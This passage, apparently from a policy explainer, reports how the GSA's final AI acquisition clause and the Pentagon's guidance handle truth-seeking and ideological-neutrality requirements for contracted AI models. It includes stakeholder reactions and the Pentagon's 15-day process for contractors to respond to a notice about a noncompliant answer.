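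Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version, which took effect on 19 October, drops most mentions of those principles and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. This keeps most of the truth-seeking principle and little of the neutrality principle. The government can still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

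In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said the changes show how unworkable the original requirement was, technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could use the phrase to reject any content they dislike.

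The Pentagon kept both principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's 20 October memo calls compliance mandatory and supplies template contract language that officials can adapt. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the wording is broad enough for officials to apply unevenly, which could deter smaller companies from bidding.

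Under the Pentagon's guidance, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that may break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The contractor could correct a wrong tariff rate by checking the official schedule. If the notice concerned slant, the contractor's best evidence would be the model's answer to the opposite request, but the budget office's guidance doesn't specify how equal the two answers have to be.
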